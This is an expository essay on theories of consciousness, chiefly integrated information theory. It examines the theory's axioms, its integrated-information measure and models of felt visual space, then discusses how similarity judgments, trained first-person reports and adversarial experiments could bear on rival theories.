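The history of the axioms also supports Klein's reading. According to *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?*, Tononi named only two main properties in his original theory, differentiation and integration. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) presented five axioms as self-evident. Under its information axiom, an experience is what it is because it differs from other possible experiences.

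The current axiom says only that an experience is specific. An earlier version also said that the experience differs from other experiences. That claim failed the theorists' own test, because one can conceive without contradiction that the present experience is the only possible one, so they now treat the difference as a consequence. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues now describe the axioms as "not necessarily self-evident" but irrefutable in *Axioms & Postulates* (2024).

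The theorists deserve credit for correcting the list, but the correction also shows that an axiom can seem beyond doubt to the people who know it best and still need changing. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, left open whether the axioms were valid, complete and independent. Completeness matters because Albantakis and colleagues infer from the list's completeness that any system with the five matching physical properties is conscious. If the list omits an essential property of experience, the theory could attribute experience to systems that have none.

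The theorists are also inconsistent in how they use unusual experiences as evidence. Albantakis and colleagues say that dreams, meditation and drugs show that people can have experiences without space, time or a sense of self, so none of these is an axiom. But when meditators report an experience with no structure at all, defenders of the theory reply that even a feeling of vastness has a left and a right half. That may be true of vastness, but if meditators' reports can show that space is not essential, their reports of an experience without parts should be taken just as seriously.

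### From an axiom to a physical system

Each axiom has a matching postulate about the physical system that has the experience. For integration, the postulate requires that the system's effects on itself cannot be reduced to the separate effects of its parts. To measure this, one considers each way of cutting the connections between parts and calculates how much the cut takes away from the system's power over its own states. The integrated information *φ* is the loss from the least damaging cut:

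*φ* = min (loss from each possible cut).

If the possible cuts cause losses of 3, 2 and 0.5, then *φ* is 0.5. If some cut causes no loss, *φ* is zero and the units don't form a single system.

The postulate doesn't follow logically from the axiom. A person's experience could be a whole even if the brain processes behind it were only loosely connected, just as a film looks continuous although it consists of separate frames. Bayne therefore suggests reading the step as an inference to the best explanation, and Albantakis and colleagues do describe it as an "inference to a good explanation". But such an inference requires considering other explanations, as someone who infers rain from wet streets should consider street cleaning. Bayne found no comparison with other explanations in the theory's literature up to 2018.

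### Taking felt space apart

The axioms concern all experience, but the theorists also analyse particular kinds. Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026), in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, summarise an account of visual space that Andrew Haun and Tononi published in 2019. In that account, one first disregards colours and objects and attends only to the extended field in which they appear.

The parts of this field are "spots", which range from the smallest region a person can pick out to the entire field. One finds the relations between spots by imagining each relation missing. A spot would feel like a point if it included no other spots, and like the whole field if no larger spot included it. If neighbouring spots did not overlap in a further spot, they would seem to be at no definite distance from each other. If two overlapping spots did not together make up another spot, space would feel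 broken into fragments. The theorists call these relations inclusion, connection and fusion.

A field of five positions in a row, A to E, has fifteen spots if every unbroken run of positions counts as a spot. BC and CD connect because they share the spot C, and they fuse into BCD. AB and DE share no spot, so they don't connect, and A, B, D and E need not form a spot without C. The smallest spot that includes both AB and DE is the whole row, and its size gives a rough measure of how far apart they are.

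People can check much of this by looking at a page, but it is harder to check that each spot "points to" itself. Grasso and colleagues call this property reflexivity and describe it as the static character of space. Moments in time, by contrast, are supposed to point away from themselves. Few people who had not read the theory would describe the left half of a page as pointing to itself. The description fits the theory's mathematics, in which a group of units can have its causes and effects among those same units, so the mathematics may have influenced the introspection.

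Grasso and colleagues also hold that seeing a word makes salient a spot that was already there, rather than creating it. This is hard to confirm by introspection, because looking for a spot may itself separate it from its surroundings.

To link experience to the brain, the theorists note that early visual areas of the cortex resemble a grid, with neighbouring cells connected to each other. In a simple model of a row of connected units, the group C, D and E has both its cause and its effect on those same units. Such groups include one another, overlap and fuse just as spots do. The theorists conclude that such grids account for the feeling of extended space.

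Even if the analysis of spots is right, this conclusion may be wrong. The runs of letters from A to E stand in the same relations, and nobody thinks the alphabet experiences space. The grid is singled out by the assumption that the structure of an experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects. This assumption helps with Newman's objection, because it fixes in advance which relations count, but varying one's experience of a page cannot support it.

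An intervention could support the theory. Grasso and colleagues predict that changing the causal structure should change the experience, even if brain activity and behaviour remain comparable. In a 2017 experiment, Chen Song, Haun and Tononi repeatedly flashed two points at the same time in different parts of people's view. They expected this to strengthen the connections between the cells that respond to those places. Afterwards, people judged the two places to be closer together. The effect was much weaker when the points were very close together or too far apart for such connections to link their cells.

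This result is encouraging for the theory, but the team did not measure the connections, and stronger connections would probably change activity too. The prediction in its pure form is difficult to test because if behaviour stays exactly the same, so do people's reports, and nobody can tell the experimenter that space feels different.

### Felt space as perspective

David Rudrauf, Kenneth Williford and colleagues start from another feature of the same experience. A person sees a room from a particular position, near things look larger than far ones, and parallel lines seem to meet in the distance. In their projective consciousness model, published in 2017, experienced space is therefore a three-dimensional projective space organised around a point of view.

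Projective geometry adds points at infinity to ordinary space. A point (*x*, *y*, *z*) is written as (*x*, *y*, *z*, 1), and multiplying all four numbers by the same nonzero amount gives the same point. Points whose fourth coordinate is 0 are the points at infinity, where parallel lines meet. For someone standing between two rails, each 0.7 metres to the side, a rail's sideways position in the view is *x*/*z*, where *z* is the distance ahead. At 5 metres the rails appear at −0.14 and 0.14, and at 50 metres at −0.014 and 0.014. They get closer together in the view but meet only at infinity. A change of perspective keeps straight lines straight, but it can change lengths, angles and whether lines are parallel.

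The two accounts leave out different things. Stretching a rubber sheet with spots drawn on it would preserve every inclusion, connection and fusion among the spots, but could make straight rails wavy. So those three relations can't explain why the rails look straight, unless we also count the smallest spots along each path. The projective model describes how the rails look, but it starts from a space of points, so it doesn't explain why a region feels extended.

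Touch provides some evidence that extension is the more basic feature. A table felt in the dark seems extended, but its edges don't seem to converge. Williford and colleagues could answer that people still feel the table from where their body is. This makes the point of view more plausible than the converging lines as a general feature of felt space.

To decide between the accounts, researchers would need a variation for which they predict different results. One possibility uses a number that no change of perspective can alter. For four points A, B, C and D in a row, it is the cross-ratio

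(AC · BD) / (BC · AD).

With four lights one unit apart, the cross-ratio is (2 · 2)/(1 · 3), or about 1.33. People who see the row at an angle may judge the gaps to be unequal, but if felt space differs from physical space only by perspective, the cross-ratio of their judgments should still be 1.33. If training like Song's shortened only the felt gap between B and C, from 1 to 0.8, the cross-ratio would become (1.8 · 1.8)/(0.8 · 2.8), or about 1.45, which a difference in perspective alone could not produce.

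That result would fit the grid account better, but defenders of the projective model could reply that the training had distorted the information to which the brain applies a perspective. The result would count against the model only if they had ruled out this reply before the experiment. The test also relies on people's judgments of distance, so researchers would first have to show that untrained people's judgments give a stable cross-ratio.

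### Working backwards to redness

The theorists' way of analysing space does not work for redness because, as they admit, introspection finds no parts in redness. Hendren and colleagues therefore want to reverse the argument and infer the parts from similarity judgments and knowledge of the brain.

They suppose that a small, densely connected group of colour-selective cells is responsible for each colour. They would calculate a causal structure, which they call a colour kernel, from each group. Two kernels might match in several ways, such as by brightness or by hue. The researchers would look for the pattern within the kernels that makes red closer to orange than to blue, as people judge it to be. That pattern would indicate what redness is made of.

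The calculation alone is a serious obstacle, because the theory requires evaluating every subset of the cells. Twenty cells have 2²⁰ − 1 non-empty subsets, over a million, and each added cell doubles the number. Nobody has yet identified the right groups of cells either.

A bigger worry is that Hendren and colleagues want to use the similarity judgments both to help characterise the experience and to validate the causal structures. If researchers search many patterns and keep the one that reproduces the colour circle, its success with the colour circle is no evidence for the theory. They would have to choose the pattern using some colours and then predict judgments about others. Taste might be a better test, because the answers are less familiar. Hendren and colleagues mention the question of whether people find a dry red wine more like a sweet red or a dry white. Correctly predicting the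 answer from the brain, before asking any drinkers, would be some evidence for the theory.

The proposal also changes the role of introspection. Defenders once gave introspection priority because it seemed to reveal the structure of experience directly. For redness, however, they would rely on a theory that they justify partly by its success with the experience of space.

### Matching similarities to brain activity

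Researchers can use similarity data without assuming a complete theory of consciousness. In 2021 Sascha Benjamin Fink, Lukas Kob and Holger Lyre proposed a structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness, the brain processes that go with particular experiences. Under this constraint, if orange looks more like red than like blue, the brain processes that go with seeing these colours should be related in a corresponding way, and researchers can rule out a candidate whose relations don't match.

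A 2009 brain-imaging study by Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger shows how this could narrow the search. They recorded patterns of activity in several visual areas while people looked at different colours. A computer could identify the colour most accurately from V1, the first area of the cortex to process most visual signals. But the most similar patterns came from similar colours only in two later areas, V4 and VO1. The structural constraint therefore favours these later areas, even though someone looking only for information about colour would choose V1.

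Paßler and Doerig argue that a pattern in the brain must both match the structure of experience and be used by other brain processes, so that its relations influence what people do, including how they judge similarity. To show why a match isn't enough, they borrow an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant's trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. Nothing about Churchill caused the trail's shape, and changing the trail wouldn't affect him. A pattern in the brain could resemble the colour circle just as accidentally.

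Their reason is that researchers compare brain activity with people's judgments, never directly with experience, and the judgments are evidence about the pattern of activity only if the pattern helps to produce them. Experimenters could test this by disturbing activity in V4, for example, and checking whether people's similarity judgments changed in the way one would predict from the altered pattern.

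Paßler and Doerig also conclude that patterns of activity can influence judgments in this way, but that the brain's anatomical layout and causal structure cannot do so by themselves. If they are right, this is a problem for integrated information theory, which identifies experience with a causal structure. Its defenders can correctly reply that connections affect reports by changing activity. But the activity would then be enough to explain the reports, so the similarity data would give no separate support to the causal structure.

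Even a pattern that the brain uses might match people's judgments because it is part of judging rather than part of the experience. To tell these apart, researchers could ask for different judgments about the same colours and look for a pattern that stays the same.

### Sorting recordings by trained reports

Lutz and colleagues made a still more modest use of first-person reports in their 2002 experiment with figures that emerge from dots. The experiment belongs to neurophenomenology, a programme that the biologist Francisco Varela proposed in 1996. Its researchers use trained subjects' descriptions of their experience to guide measurements of the brain, and use the measurements to guide the descriptions.

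The researchers took the categories of readiness from descriptions that the four participants gave while practising. In some trials participants felt steadily ready for the figure, in others passing thoughts fragmented their readiness, and in others they were not ready at all. On each trial they held their gaze in position for about seven seconds before the figure appeared. The researchers sorted the recordings by the participants' reports and analysed each group separately.

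The synchronised activity that distinguished prepared from unprepared trials recurred when the team recorded the same person again, though its precise location and timing differed between people. Each person provided many trials, so the study can show that the reports corresponded to something in that person's brain activity, but four people are too few to show how common any of these patterns is.

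This use requires much less of introspection than the axioms do. The participants only had to tell one trial from another, and the recordings provided a check. They did not have to know what every experience must be like, or even what readiness consists of. Because the task required so little, the result also provides little evidence about which theory of consciousness is right. All of the theories are compatible with readiness making a difference to the brain.

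### What a finding needs before it can favour a theory

A finding can favour one theory over another only if the theories make it likely to different degrees. Bayes' rule expresses this as

odds after the finding = odds before × *P*(finding | theory 1) / *P*(finding | theory 2),

where *P*(finding | theory 1) is how probable the finding would be if theory 1 were true. If a shortened felt distance has a probability of 0.8 on one theory and 0.2 on the other, observing it makes the first theory's odds four times as high. If both theories give it 0.8, the odds don't change, however carefully people have established the finding.

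The main weakness of the axioms as evidence for integrated information theory is that they may also fit other theories. *What Is Consciousness?* argues that they fit equally well with theories on which a living thing infers what lies outside it in order to survive. On such a theory, for example, experience would have parts because the world that the living thing infers has an interconnected pattern. Bayne still counts integrated information theory's natural explanation of unity in its favour, while many of its rivals don't try to explain unity. But unity isn't unlikely under a rival theory just because that theory hasn't yet addressed it.

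The finding must also come from people the theory has not influenced. If observers learn to look for spots that include, connect and fuse, their agreement is weak evidence that space has that structure. It would be better to collect descriptions and distance judgments from people who haven't heard of projective geometry or the theory's spots, and have analysts who don't know the predictions classify the responses.

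Finally, theorists have to commit to the steps that link the experience to the measurement. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a large experiment testing predictions that defenders of integrated information theory and the rival global neuronal workspace theory had approved in advance. According to workspace theory, a content becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes. Integrated information theorists had predicted lasting synchrony between areas at the back of the brain while a picture remained visible, but the team did not find it. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity when the picture disappeared, and the team largely failed to find that too.

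Neither failure counted against an axiom. The prediction about synchrony depended on further assumptions about which brain areas matter and how their integration would appear in a recording, so a defender could give up one of those assumptions and keep everything derived from introspection. An experiment on felt space would face the same problem. Before it begins, each side should write down what distances it expects people to report between each pair of flashed lights, and which of its assumptions it will abandon if they report something else.
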